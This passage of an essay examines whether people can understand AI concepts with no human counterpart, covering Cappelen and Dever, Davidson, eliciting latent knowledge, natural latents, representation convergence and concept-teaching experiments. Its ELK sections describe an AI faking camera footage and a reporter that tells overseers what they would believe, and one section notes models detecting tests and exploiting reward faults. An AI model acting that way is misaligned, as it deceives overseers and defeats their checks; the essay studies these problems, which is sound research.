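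It also becomes harder for a hearer to refer challenges back to the speaker. If a customer asks why nobody can read a message after a laptop theft, the manager might send him to the system's explanation. The customer would find nothing there about stolen keys, because the system never made that claim, so it would be unfair to blame the system if the claim were false. Goldberg warns of this loss. Pollock's version of the alternative avoids it when the two contents represent the same state of affairs, since the system's reasons then bear on what the manager believes. Peet's version doesn't always avoid it. If a guest's hidden beer turned up after all, Sam couldn't fairly complain that Marie had been wrong about the beer she bought.

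The manager can avoid much of this by passing on the system's exact sentence and keeping her paraphrase separate. A cryptographer who works for the customer could then recover the original claim and check the explanation against it, even if nobody between him and the system understood more than half of the claim.

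## Systems whose concepts have no human counterpart

The manager can ask cryptographers what the system's technical terms mean. But a capable system might find a pattern that no human has the concepts to describe. A report of that pattern would have alien content, meaning content that human language and thought cannot currently express.

### A cause that fits no human category

In *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, Cappelen and Dever imagine a community in which average lifespans are falling and nobody can work out why. Researchers give a data-mining system medical records, weather data, court rulings, social media posts and GPS records of traffic. The system identifies one crucial factor and locates it in some hospital patients, a flock of migratory birds and a recent high-pressure system.

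Suppose a health official has to act on this. How much trouble she is in depends on how strange the factor is.

- It may be something that merely lacks a name, such as an undiscovered disease. She already has the concept of a disease, so doctors could describe this one in ordinary medical language once they had found it.
- It may be a category that cuts across human ones. Perhaps it covers some of what we call disease, some of what we call violence and some kinds of weather, and leaves out the rest of each. She would at least know that it is a category, because the system sorts cases into those that have the factor and those that don't. She might learn it from examples.
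- It may have no familiar logical structure. Cappelen and Dever describe a map-making system that is free to redesign its own maps. It might adopt a strange geometry, merge distances with dates and political relations, and use symbols that have meaning only in combination. Such a map need not say of any particular thing that it has any particular property, so it might contain no claim that she could accept or reject.

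### English words with other meanings

Cappelen and Dever argue that a system doesn't avoid this problem just by answering in English. If a credit-scoring system prints "Lucie is high risk", it takes further argument to show that the output means that Lucie is high risk, because the system might be using English words for categories of its own. The output of GPT-3, an early language model, might not have truth conditions at all, and might work more like a set of constraints on probabilities.

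Cappelen and Dever's point rests on metasemantics, the study of what makes words mean what they do. Some philosophers think speakers' intentions fix meaning, while others appeal to conventions or a word's causal history. An account based on intentions won't apply directly to a system that has none. English conventions might instead fix the meaning of GPT-3's sentences, as they fix the meaning of ours. Cappelen and Dever grant that this is possible but think we don't have to accept it. They suggest that the way Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, collected GPT-3's training text might help determine what the model's sentences mean.

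The appeal to convention is more plausible for systems that people train, correct and consult in English, but it doesn't prevent bad decisions. Suppose the credit system has picked up a spending pattern that usually goes with missed payments, and Lucie fits it because she has just moved house. The system's statement about her is false if English conventions apply, but otherwise it may be true and the lender may have misread it. In both cases, the lender turns down a good customer.

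### Whether untranslatable content makes sense

Davidson (1974) argues in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* that we can't make sense of a language that we couldn't translate at all. He treats a conceptual scheme as a set of languages that people can translate into one another, so a scheme wholly alien to ours would need such an untranslatable language.

Davidson argues that if we can't translate anything a creature does, we have no good reason to regard it as speech. A person who asserts that perseverance keeps honour bright presents himself as believing exactly that, and we can hardly credit him with so specific a belief unless we can translate his words. Davidson admits that this leaves the link between translation and belief unclear, and he later adds another argument, which *On Davidson's Refutation of Conceptual Schemes and Conceptual Relativism* (Wang, 2009) reconstructs. To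 say that an alien scheme fits the evidence is to say that it is largely true, and Davidson thinks that we can't understand truth in a language apart from translation.

Davidson also considers whether we could understand an alien language through a chain of translations. Suppose we can translate Saturnian into English, and Saturnians can translate Plutonian into Saturnian, but nobody can translate Plutonian directly into English. He asks how we would know that a Saturnian was translating anything. If the Saturnian told us so, we would wonder whether we had understood him. An overseer would face a similar doubt if she relied on a chain of AI systems in which each system explained the next, more capable one.

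Partial failure is closer to the health official's case. Wang explains that an interpreter has to work out what a speaker means and what he believes at the same time. Davidson's solution is the principle of charity, under which the interpreter assumes that most of the speaker's beliefs are true. When the two still seem to disagree, she can always attribute the disagreement to a difference in belief, so nothing could establish that the speaker has different concepts. According to the abstract on PhilPapers, Davidson concludes that if we succeed in interpreting someone we needn't speak of two schemes, and that if we fail "there is no ground for speaking of two".

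Cappelen and Dever give two replies.

- Translation can fail even where it has something to work on. We might recognise that aliens were sorting objects intelligently, guided by beliefs and desires, and find that none of our categories sorts things as theirs do.
- Davidson's method may not apply to AI systems at all. It needs a subject with beliefs and desires, rational actions or knowledge, and an AI system may have none of these. They consider this the more important reply.

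Davidson could respond to the second reply that if a system has no beliefs, its output may have no content, alien or otherwise. Cappelen and Dever recognize the risk of attributing content where there is none. They imagine someone who claims that his pet rock is saying that it's snowing, because quartz crystals give rocks their meanings. To rule out such claims, they ask what content does for us, such as explaining actions or letting us assess reasoning, and whether anything in the system plays a similar role.

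The data-mining system would do better than the rock at prediction. Researchers could withhold the death records of 50 districts and see whether the system predicted them. If it did, they would have evidence that it was tracking something real before they had translated anything. That would answer the worry that we could recognise an alien category only by translating it, though it wouldn't show that the system was making a claim, since a thermometer also tracks something real.

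Wang objects instead that Davidson refutes only Quine's notion of a conceptual scheme, which identifies a scheme with a language and the sentences its speakers hold true. Even if Davidson is right, his conclusion leaves room for alien content in the sense used here. He accepts that a new idea, such as simultaneity in relativity theory, can transform a science, and insists only that we can explain the change in a single language. But nobody in 1850 could have explained relativistic simultaneity in English, because English speakers had yet to acquire the theory. The official may need to act years before anyone acquires the concept she lacks.

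Davidson's paper even supports the point about English output, since he warns that people who keep an old vocabulary may not have kept the concepts that went with it. If strange beliefs are as hard to distinguish from strange concepts as he thinks, then when the AI classes a high-pressure weather system with hospital patients, the official can't tell whether it has made a mistake about the weather or has a category that rightly includes both.

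### Pairing the alien concept with a human one

Cappelen and Dever propose two ways to deal with alien content. They call the first bridging, which means finding a human content that corresponds to the alien one closely enough to be useful.

The simplest way to interpret a concept with no human counterpart is to substitute a similar human one. Suppose the factor is present in 100 of the country's 1,000 districts, that 100 districts are damp and lie under a bird migration route, and that 90 districts are in both groups. If the official takes "this district has the factor" to mean "this district is damp and under the route", she will be right about 90 of the 100 districts that the system identifies. A hearer can sometimes gain knowledge by believing something close to what the speaker asserted, provided that the two claims don't agree by luck. So she may know her version of the claim when the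 district is marshy and in the middle of the route, where one category could hardly apply without the other, but not when the district is a borderline case.

Her description could also fail when she acts on it. If damp ground is correlated with the factor but doesn't cause it, draining the marshes won't save anyone, and it will break the correlation that made the description useful.

Another kind of bridge uses the partial overlap between the system's concepts and the official's. Just as a description of a painting captures only some of what the painting shows, the official might accept only the part of the system's claim that she can express, for instance that something in this district is shortening lives. She can know that much if the system is reliable and she is entitled to trust it, but this would give her little help in deciding what to do.

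If a system's contents are neither similar to ours nor overlap with them, Cappelen and Dever suggest matching contents by the role they play. "Ouch" expresses pain rather than describing it, but a listener can treat it as playing the same role as "I am in pain". Likewise, sailors who reach port by following an incomprehensible map might treat one of its symbols as playing the same role as "keep left here". Cappelen and Dever doubt that this is strictly communication. If the sailors come to know that they should keep left, they know it from the map's record of safe voyages, and what they know isn't what the map expressed.

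Any translation of a system's concept into human terms is hard to check, because nobody can compare a human concept directly with one that no human has. An official using the system can only compare how the two concepts sort particular cases. If they agree on 900 districts that her staff have studied, that is good evidence that they will agree on similar districts and weaker evidence that they will agree on unusual ones.

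### Adopting the system's concept

The other remedy is integration, in which people add the alien content to their own language. The official could introduce a word for the factor. Cappelen and Dever suggest "gloobish" and distinguish two ways of giving it a meaning.

With semantic deference, the system is part of the word's meaning. "Gloobish" means "has the feature that the system picks out when its red light flashes". Anyone can stipulate this, and if the light is reliable, the official can easily know that a certain valley is gloobish, but she has learned very little. Cappelen and Dever compare this to stipulating that "iliadic" means whatever the opening of the *Iliad* means in Greek. Someone who knows no Greek gets nothing from the new word that she couldn't have got by quoting the line.

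The official is therefore in much the same position as the person whose Finnish friend says that a line in the newspaper is true. She can still use what she knows to decide to send doctors to the valley, if lifespans have always fallen where the light flashed. But she can't work out whether gloobishness spreads through water, or recognise it when the light is off.

With metasemantic deference, the system's use of a word fixes what the word means, but the system isn't part of the meaning. If the system is picking out some property P, "gloobish" simply means P. The two versions give different results if technicians rewire the light to respond to rain. On the semantic version, rainy places now count as gloobish, whereas on the metasemantic version, the valley is as gloobish as before and the light no longer reliably indicates what is gloobish.

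Metasemantic deference would let the official believe the same proposition that the system put forward. Putnam relied on it when he used "elm" without being able to recognise one. Cappelen and Dever give two reasons to doubt that it works with machines. First, deferring to someone may partly consist in respecting them as knowing more about the subject, and an AI system may not know anything. Second, deference may fix meanings only because of how human languages happen to work. If the system's contents depend on causal interactions with other users, people might acquire them by working with it for a while. But if they depend on conventions of truthfulness and trust, a machine may be unable to take part in any, and there would then be no convention for people to join.

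The worry about respect may not be fatal, because words can get their meaning without an expert. In 1868 astronomers saw a yellow line in the sun's light that matched no known element. Norman Lockyer attributed it to a new one, helium, almost three decades before chemists isolated the gas on Earth. A spectroscope connected the word to the gas, so the connection didn't depend on respect for an expert's opinion. The official might similarly use "gloobish" to mean whatever the flagged cases have in common.

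However, Lockyer knew he was naming an element. The flagged cases have countless things in common, including that they all appear in the system's data. Unless the official knows what sort of property she is looking for, it is unclear which one she has named. Naming from examples should therefore work better for an undiscovered disease than for a category that cuts across disease, violence and weather.

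Even if she succeeds in having the proposition in mind, she may not have enough warrant to know it. Like the manager with borrowed content, she wouldn't recognise evidence against her belief, and no human could explain the word to her. She would gain much more by learning to identify gloobish districts without the light. That requires a concept humans can learn, and researchers have begun to test whether people can learn concepts taken from machines.

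### The guarded diamond

Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, ask how a system that thinks in unfamiliar terms could be made to answer questions in familiar ones. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) sets out the problem with a story about a vault.

An AI system operates a building full of sensors and machinery designed to protect a diamond. Its predictor takes camera footage and a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. People rate the predicted videos, and the system carries out the actions whose video would get the best rating. Some sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow. One of them might replace the diamond with a fake, or make the camera show a diamond that is no longer there. The predicted video would still look perfect and get a high rating.

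In some sense, the predictor must "know" about the tampering, since it correctly predicts what the camera will show afterwards. The developers try to draw out this knowledge by adding a reporter, a second part of the model that uses the predictor's internal computations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" They train the reporter on simple situations where people are sure of the answers, and hope it will stay honest in harder ones.

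Two very different reporters would do well in this training. One, which Christiano and colleagues call the direct translator, converts what the predictor has computed into human terms. The other, the human simulator, works out what a person would believe after watching the video.

| What happens | What the video shows | Direct translator's answer | Human simulator's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | The diamond | It is in the room | It is in the room |
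| A robber takes it in plain view | An empty pedestal | It is gone | It is gone |
| A robber takes it and fakes the video perfectly | The diamond | It is gone | It is in the room |

The training data can't include correct labels for cases like the last one, because the people who write the labels would be fooled too. On all the other cases the two reporters give the same answers, so they get the same score and training has no basis for selecting the honest one. If people also mislabel some of those cases, the wrong reporter scores higher. Suppose they label 10,000 cases and get 100 wrong. The simulator can match all 10,000 labels, but a translator that always answers correctly matches only 9,900.

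The direct translator is a bridge in Cappelen and Dever's sense. A person might think of the diamond as being in the vault, in a robber's bag or abroad, while the predictor might represent only what is at each point in space. The translator then has to search those points for the diamond and report which human description fits. This translation is easy to describe because we know both sets of concepts. Christiano and colleagues worry most about messy mismatches, in which people wouldn't recognise the predictor's abstractions as abstractions.

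An honest reporter would be useful even then. The vault's owner wouldn't have to understand the trick to learn that the diamond was gone, because she knows what a diamond is. Similarly, the reporter couldn't name the factor in the health official's language, but it could tell her whether closing a port would reduce deaths.

### Attempts to separate the two reporters

Christiano and colleagues look for a training method that would work however the predictor thinks, and they reject a method as soon as they can describe a plausible case in which it fails. They first try giving the reporter better data.

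- One person could operate the vault, try to fool the others, and then label the results correctly. This defeats a reporter that copies a naive observer. It doesn't defeat one that reasons as well as possible with human concepts and checks for every trick a human could devise.
- AI assistants could help people learn more science, so that they could label harder cases. But the predictor may learn things from data much more cheaply than anyone could turn them into human science.
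- People could adopt the best predictive model that a computer can find and use it to label the data. But this model might have no component that corresponds to a diamond or a robber, so people might not know how to use it to answer the original question.

Christiano and colleagues think people might recognise the right translation of a model's concepts once they could inspect the model, even if those concepts are alien to them, but they don't have a procedure that would guarantee it.

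*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* also considers penalising features that a dishonest reporter is likely to have. A human simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, so a penalty on complexity might rule it out. But if the predictor's model is large and strange enough, the honest translator could be even more complicated. The paper considers a penalty on computation more promising, because the translator can reuse work that the predictor has already done. However, it identifies no data set that would make this advantage decisive, and leaves the question open.

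None of this shows that ordinary training would produce a human simulator. In 2021, researchers at the Alignment Research Center were optimistic about making significant progress by the end of 2022. The center held a contest for new proposals, and one that received an honourable mention used pairs of situations with identical videos, one with the real diamond and one with a hacked camera. *ELK prize results* explains that a human simulator must give the same answers in both, so the proposal rewards reporters whose answers differ. But a reporter could earn this reward by responding to any hidden difference between the two situations, even one unrelated to the diamond.

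A more recent paper, *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026), explains why behaviour alone is a weak test. It distinguishes truthful answers, which are correct, from honest ones, which report what the system considers most probable. It then proves two results about a system trained on an evaluator's feedback.

- If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the system can learn to predict, every system that always does as well as possible by the training objective will simulate the evaluator.
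- If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce a simulator. This holds for any method that has no preference among systems that perform equally well in training.

For example, engineers might correctly label a thousand programs as sound or faulty. A system trained on these labels could learn to detect faults in general or only the faults that engineers notice. The two would give different results only on a program whose fault is too subtle for the engineers to notice. The manager has the same reason for concern if her system learned about security from designs that cryptographers could assess.

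The theorem shows that a method of this kind can't guarantee honesty, but it doesn't show that dishonesty is likely. It also assumes that the system and its developers divide the world into the same variables and that every question clearly refers to one of them, so the difficulty arises even when they share the same concepts. Friedl and colleagues ask what would count as an honest answer when a question concerns something that has no counterpart in the system's model.

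*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes using the variation between evaluators to teach a model how its answers should differ with the quality of oversight. Developers then ask it to answer as if an ideal evaluator were checking. If better evaluators consistently reward truer answers, the model might continue the trend. But it might instead answer as if the ideal evaluator were a very careful human with the same concepts as the others, which would fit the training data equally well.

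Researchers can also look inside a model, which the theorem about feedback on behaviour doesn't rule out. The same paper cites work by Burns and colleagues (2022), who used no labelled answers to find directions in models' activations that carry information about truth. An overseer would still need evidence that such a direction tracks what is true rather than what people would believe, in cases where the two differ.

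### The case for shared abstractions

All these worries would be less serious if capable systems tended to arrive at human concepts anyway, as John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis predicts. LessWrong's *Natural Abstraction* starts with the observation that only a little information about most things matters far away from them. A planet's position and mass affect other planets, but the arrangement of its pebbles hardly does. The hypothesis is that humans typically use summaries of this information as concepts, and that a wide variety of minds will learn approximately the same ones.

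Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a related claim. Suppose Alice and Bob each have a model that explains two sets of observations, X₁ and X₂, by means of a latent variable, which is something that the model uses but that neither of them observes directly. Call Alice's variable Λ. It is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation.** Λ accounts for the whole connection between the observations, so that once Λ is known, X₁ gives no further information about X₂. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).
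- **Redundancy.** Either set of observations is enough to determine Λ, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

Temperature is their standard example. Take two well-separated portions of a gas that has settled to a steady state. Measuring either portion gives the temperature of both, and once you know it, you can learn almost nothing more about one portion from the motion of the molecules in the other.

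The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob assign the same probabilities to the observations and that Bob's variable also satisfies mediation. If Alice's variable Λ is natural, then Bob's variable determines it, because Bob's variable must capture anything the two sets of observations share, and Λ can be read from either set. Bob's model of the gas must therefore include the temperature, however strange the rest of the model is.

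Conversely, if Alice wants a guarantee that covers every variable Bob might use, her variable has to be natural. Bob could use X₁ or X₂ itself as his variable, so Alice's must be recoverable from each. A comment on the forum version of *Natural Latents* points out that this converse requires assuming that Alice's variable satisfies mediation. Otherwise she could choose a constant, which anyone can translate because it carries no information.

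The conditions rarely hold exactly, but Wentworth and Lorell show that small departures from them cause only small errors. In one example, someone tosses a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000. Unless the coin is nearly fair, the side that came up more often in one batch probably did so in the other too. The average uncertainty that remains is about 0.058 bits, compared with 1 bit for a fair toss. The theorem then guarantees that knowing the coin's bias would leave at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the more common side.

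This result helps the vault's owner more than the health official. The owner already has the concept of a diamond. If that concept is a natural latent over some observations that she and the system predict equally well, any model that explains those observations must contain the information a direct translator needs. In the official's case, only the system has the concept. The theorem's guarantee that she can recover it applies only if her own model already explains the connection between, say, the hospital records and the birds' movements, but she consulted the system because she couldn't explain that connection.

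The guarantee is also weakest when someone tampers with the cameras, which is when the owner most needs it. Suppose she has two cameras and a robber can feed both the same false picture. Each camera then shows where the diamond appears to be, which may not be where it is. If tampering is rare, the apparent and real positions nearly always match, so the difference between them will barely affect a measure of average error. Other observations might reveal the real position, but she would have to find them and be able to predict them as well as the system does.

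The theorem also does not provide a way to carry out the translation. Bob's variable could determine Alice's and still make it too hard to compute, just as the product of two large primes determines its factors but makes them hard to find. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that people and systems would still have to work out which words refer to which natural latents.

The broader hypothesis has empirical as well as mathematical support. Wentworth and Lorell note that babies learn words from a handful of examples, which suggests that they have already picked out most of the things a word could refer to. They also cite findings of human-interpretable features inside neural networks and of similar representations in different networks. These findings make it less likely that an AI's concepts would be entirely alien to us. But researchers who search a network for concepts they recognise will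 tend to overlook the others, so their successes don't show how many they have missed.

Whether AI systems keep human concepts as they improve may depend on the kind of concept. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* argues that systems that have learned to recognise dogs, tables or diamonds will probably keep roughly the human concept, because there may be no better way to predict what people will classify as a dog. It predicts more divergence in theoretical concepts, which humans themselves have often replaced. The ancient Greeks had much the same idea of a dog as we do, but a different idea of matter. The paper also predicts that systems will invent concepts for special purposes, as people invented the concept of a pawn for chess, which nobody would need without the game.

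On this view, the owner has a fairly good chance of getting an answer about her diamond in terms she shares with the system. The factor is more like a theoretical concept, so the official may do better to ask what will happen to people in the valley than what the factor is.

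## Experiments on matching and teaching machine concepts

If capable systems arrive at human concepts by themselves, the health official may already have words for most of what her system finds. If they don't, she needs a way to learn its concepts. Researchers have tested both possibilities, mostly in settings much simpler than hers.

### Comparing what two networks treat as alike

A neural network turns each input into a long list of numbers. Two networks' lists may differ in length, and their entries don't correspond, so researchers compare which inputs each network places close together. Suppose they show two networks the same 1,000 photographs and find each photograph's ten nearest neighbours in each network. If four of a beagle photograph's ten neighbours are the same in both networks, that photograph's overlap is 0.4. The networks' score is the average overlap across all the photographs.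 Networks with nothing in common would score about 0.01.

In 2024 Huh and colleagues used this kind of score to support their Platonic Representation Hypothesis. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) describes it as the claim that models converge on a shared statistical representation of the world as they become more capable, even if they differ in design, training data and type of input.

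Part of this apparent convergence was an effect of network size. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that making a network deeper or wider can by itself raise its similarity scores. To correct for this, the paper compares each score with the scores obtained when inputs are paired at random. Suppose two small networks score 0.20 and two large ones score 0.35, but with random pairing they score 0.05 and 0.20. Both pairs are then 0.15 above chance, so the large networks are no more alike than the small ones.

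After this correction, most of the convergence disappeared on measures that compare the overall arrangement of the inputs. Networks still matched in which inputs were neighbours, even when one handled images and the other text, but not in how far apart the neighbours were. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) likewise notes that the link between a model's performance and its similarity to other models holds only for neighbour overlap. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) points out that this measure ignores distances.

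Even perfect agreement about neighbours wouldn't show that two networks represent the same thing. One network might arrange encryption protocols by how secure they are and another by how new they are. If newer protocols are usually more secure, the two arrangements will look much the same. Two networks can also arrange concepts differently and still represent the same thing. A biologist may associate whales with cows and a sailor may associate them with sharks, but both can believe that there is a whale in the harbour.

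*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) makes the related criticism that the hypothesis needs a stronger account of what determines a representation's content. Without one, it argues, researchers may mistake a spurious correlation for a representation. One difficulty is what philosophers call the disjunction problem. If an internal state responds to cows and occasionally to horses in poor light, it might represent cows and sometimes be wrong, or represent "cow or dimly lit horse" and always be right. Even if two networks shared this state, their similarity wouldn't settle which content it has.

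These studies also compare models with other models, which might converge on concepts that people lack. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, allows a better comparison with humans. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) reports that researchers could accurately predict many human chess concepts from the program's activations, although it was never trained on human games. This is some support for the natural abstraction hypothesis, at least in a game where humans and machines have the same rules and the same goal.

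In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) accept that the gap between human and machine concepts may have seemed to narrow while machines were catching up with us. They expect it to widen again because superhuman systems will do things we don't yet know how to do. But doing new things doesn't necessarily require new concepts, since a chess program could beat every human by using the same concepts and calculating further ahead.

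### What a model is ready to say

A more direct way to look for familiar concepts is to find which of a model's internal states it could put into words. Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, built a tool for this called the Jacobian lens. For each word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary, they measured how a small change in the activations at a given layer affects the model's chance of producing that word, either immediately or later in the text. They averaged the effect over 1,000 prompts to separate what a state generally disposes the model to say from what it leads to in one context. This gives each word its own direction in the activations. They call the states that combine a few of these directions the J-space.

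The lens often shows words that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. As Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, for example, the lens showed "halfway" and "done". A model with its J-space suppressed could still write fluently and draw many automatic inferences, but it struggled with more complex internal reasoning. Yet most of the features a model represents lie outside the J-space.

Models represent many things that people can easily describe, such as a word's part of speech and the number of characters in a line. A state may therefore lie outside the J-space just because the model rarely needs to mention it, so we shouldn't infer that most of what a model represents is alien.

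A state that the lens can read may still represent an unfamiliar concept. The lens describes everything in words the model already has, so a concept with no human counterpart would show up as a list of the nearest words. If the official's system ran on a language model, the lens might show "disease", "storm" and "violence" when the system detected the factor that shortens lives. She would learn roughly what the factor is associated with, but not which diseases it includes or why it leaves out most storms. Gurnee and colleagues also acknowledge that the basic lens finds only concepts that correspond to a single vocabulary entry.

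The lens therefore can't measure how much of a model's content is beyond human language, but it may help an overseer discover something the model represents but leaves out of its answers. In safety tests, the lens sometimes showed "fake" and "fictional" when a model detected that it was being tested, and it showed "reward" and "bias" in a model that developers had trained to exploit faults in its reward system. If the lens showed "vulnerable" while the manager's system was telling her that her protocol was secure, she would have a reason to investigate, though a weak one by itself, since any careful discussion of security has to consider vulnerabilities.

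### Naming a machine's concept

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim recommend inventing a word when no existing one fits. They compare this to chess players' use of "fork" and "pin" for patterns that would otherwise take a long time to describe. A new word can also guard against wishful interpretation. Researchers once found part of a network that responded differently to positive and negative reviews and called it the "sentiment neuron", which made it easy to assume that it represented the same thing people mean by sentiment.

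Their method for adding a word has three steps:

1. Add a new token to a language model's vocabulary. The model represents each token by a list of numbers called an embedding, and the new token gets its own.
2. Put the token into ordinary requests, such as "Give me a ___ answer".
3. Adjust the new embedding, and nothing else, until the model favours answers that show the concept over answers that don't.

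The rest of the model stays fixed, so it behaves exactly as before whenever the word isn't in the prompt.

Two of the paper's three demonstrations each give the model Gemma a new word for something humans want. The first word made Gemma much more likely to write answers of a requested length. The second made its answers more varied. When asked to guess a number from one to nine, Gemma usually said five or seven, so even 100 guesses had about a 20 per cent chance of including a randomly chosen target. The second word raised this chance substantially.

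The remaining demonstration conveys a concept from machine to human, the direction an overseer needs. Gemma scored its own answers, and the researchers trained a word on the contrast between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring ones. They then asked for answers that were "extremely" good in this sense, which Gemma scored at 3.8 out of 5 on average, and answers that were "extremely not" good, which averaged 3.2. The researchers read some of the answers and saw that Gemma's scores favoured rich, effusive language and were often lower for refusals.

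Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim accept that someone can refer to a concept without understanding it. It might help if the model could define the word for it. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, trained new words for seven simple concepts and asked Gemma what they meant. To check its answers, they replaced the new word in a request with a definition or a synonym and tested whether Gemma behaved the same way. The table shows how far each request moved Gemma from its usual behaviour (0 per cent) towards the training examples (100 per cent).

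| Concept | New word | Long definition | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Incorrect answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Frequent use of the word "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Average of all seven concepts | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The long definitions did well, but Gemma didn't write them alone. A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, condensed Gemma's answers to twelve questions into a single instruction. A definition can also produce the right behaviour without accurately conveying what the word means. The definition of the new word for incorrect answers was an instruction to be confused or unhelpful, perhaps by replying with a random word or a string of characters. It produced even more wrong answers than the word itself did, but someone who learned the word from this definition would think it meant nonsense, and wouldn't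 apply it to a clear, confident falsehood.

Sometimes the model's own account makes no sense to people. Gemma offered "lack" as a synonym for the word that stood for single-sentence answers. When the researchers asked it for "a lack answer", its average reply fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. With the same request, Gemini 2.5 Flash's median reply fell from 37 sentences to 4. This is a small, real example of Cappelen and Dever's worry that a system may use an English word in its own way. It also shows that two models, here from the same company, can agree with each other without either agreeing with us.

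Nearly all these concepts came from people, so the tests don't show whether a model could explain a concept that people lack. The closest case was a new word for answers that a stronger Gemini model would rate as more probable than its usual answer, a quality readers can't easily see. Gemma produced such answers 67 per cent of the time when the researchers used the word, and 28 per cent of the time when they gave it examples instead. But they tested only whether Gemma could produce these answers, not whether people could learn to recognise them.

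In that study Gemma could read the new words but not write them, so it couldn't have used them to communicate. This limitation can probably be overcome. In examples from *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence* (2026), a small model that had learned embeddings for "wug" and "wugs" could write both, usually choosing the singular after "one" and the plural after larger numbers.

### Teaching grandmasters without words

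The best evidence that people can learn a machine's concepts comes from an experiment that didn't use words. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts in AlphaZero that human players lacked, and tried to teach them to four of the world's best players.

They treated a concept as a direction in AlphaZero's activations. To find candidates, they began with positions where two versions of the program, one somewhat stronger than the other, preferred different moves. AlphaZero plans by exploring many possible sequences of moves, so the researchers could compare the sequence it chose with worse ones it had considered. They then looked for a direction along which the chosen sequence always scored at least as high as the worse ones. If zₜ⁺ and zₜ⁻ are the activations after t moves of the chosen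 and the worse sequence, the direction v solves

minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v · zₜ⁺ ≥ v · zₜ⁻ for every t.

Here ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of v's entries. Keeping it small sets most entries to zero, so that v picks out something simple. When a plan was meant to avoid something, the researchers reversed the inequality.

Many directions found this way are useless or already familiar, so each candidate had to pass two tests.

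- **Teachability.** The pupil was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the final version's move in fewer than 20 per cent of the positions that exemplified the concept. The researchers trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. This filter removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates.
- **Novelty.** The researchers recorded AlphaZero's activations for 17,184 positions from its own games and as many from human games. They kept a concept only if they could reconstruct it more accurately from AlphaZero's games. This removed a further 27.1 per cent of those that were left.

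Fewer than 2 in 100 candidates passed both tests. The novelty test shows that a pattern is less prominent in human games, but it doesn't show that no human has the concept, since a grandmaster might understand an idea that rarely comes up in play.

Each grandmaster worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles for each. They first tried the puzzles unaided, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles for the same concepts. The researchers divided the puzzles between the two rounds at random and never named or described the concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

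| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

All four improved, but most by only a few puzzles. Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. If a rise and a fall were equally likely, at least 8 of the 10 changes would be rises about 5 per cent of the time. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but given these counts, the standard error must be at least about 0.32. They call the study a proof of concept, which seems right.

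The lack of a control group is a more serious problem than the small sample. The grandmasters might have improved because they got used to the task or noticed that these puzzles reward surprising moves. Schut and colleagues mention the second possibility but think it less likely with players who routinely look for such moves. They could have tested it by having other grandmasters study AlphaZero's solutions to equally hard positions unrelated to these concepts. They did make a similar comparison with the machine pupils, which learned more from positions that shared a concept than from random ones. The evidence that the positions share something a machine can learn is therefore stronger than the evidence that the grandmasters learned it.

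### Whether the grandmasters grasped a concept

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero moved it further along the same diagonal, so that Black would attack it with a pawn, and then brought it back to the grandmaster's square. The apparently wasted move draws the pawn forward, which weakens the protection around Black's king, and a later queen sacrifice works only because of that weakness. After studying the solution, the grandmaster called the move "clever" and explained in ordinary chess terms what it provoked. The grandmaster's score on puzzles for this concept rose from zero out of four to two out of four.

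The grandmaster clearly understood that plan, but it is much less clear that he or she grasped a concept uniting it with the other puzzles. Schut and colleagues say that it isn't obvious what these positions have in common, and they warn that their own descriptions may not capture it. They did find links to familiar concepts, such as having more space on the board, but these links explain the machine's concept only in part.

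People can also learn to do something correctly without having the concept that describes it. Most English speakers say "a big red ball" and not "a red big ball", though many have never heard that adjectives have an order. The grandmasters may likewise have improved without learning the concepts. All the test puzzles came from concepts they had just studied, so a player could have improved merely by learning to distrust the natural move. A stricter test would include similar-looking positions where AlphaZero's plan fails, and ask players to identify them.

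However, the scores may understate what the grandmasters learned. The study's preprint (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) reports that in the final round the players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments but played another. The researchers counted these answers as wrong, although the players may have seen the idea and misjudged whether it would work.

### What would show that people share a machine's proposition

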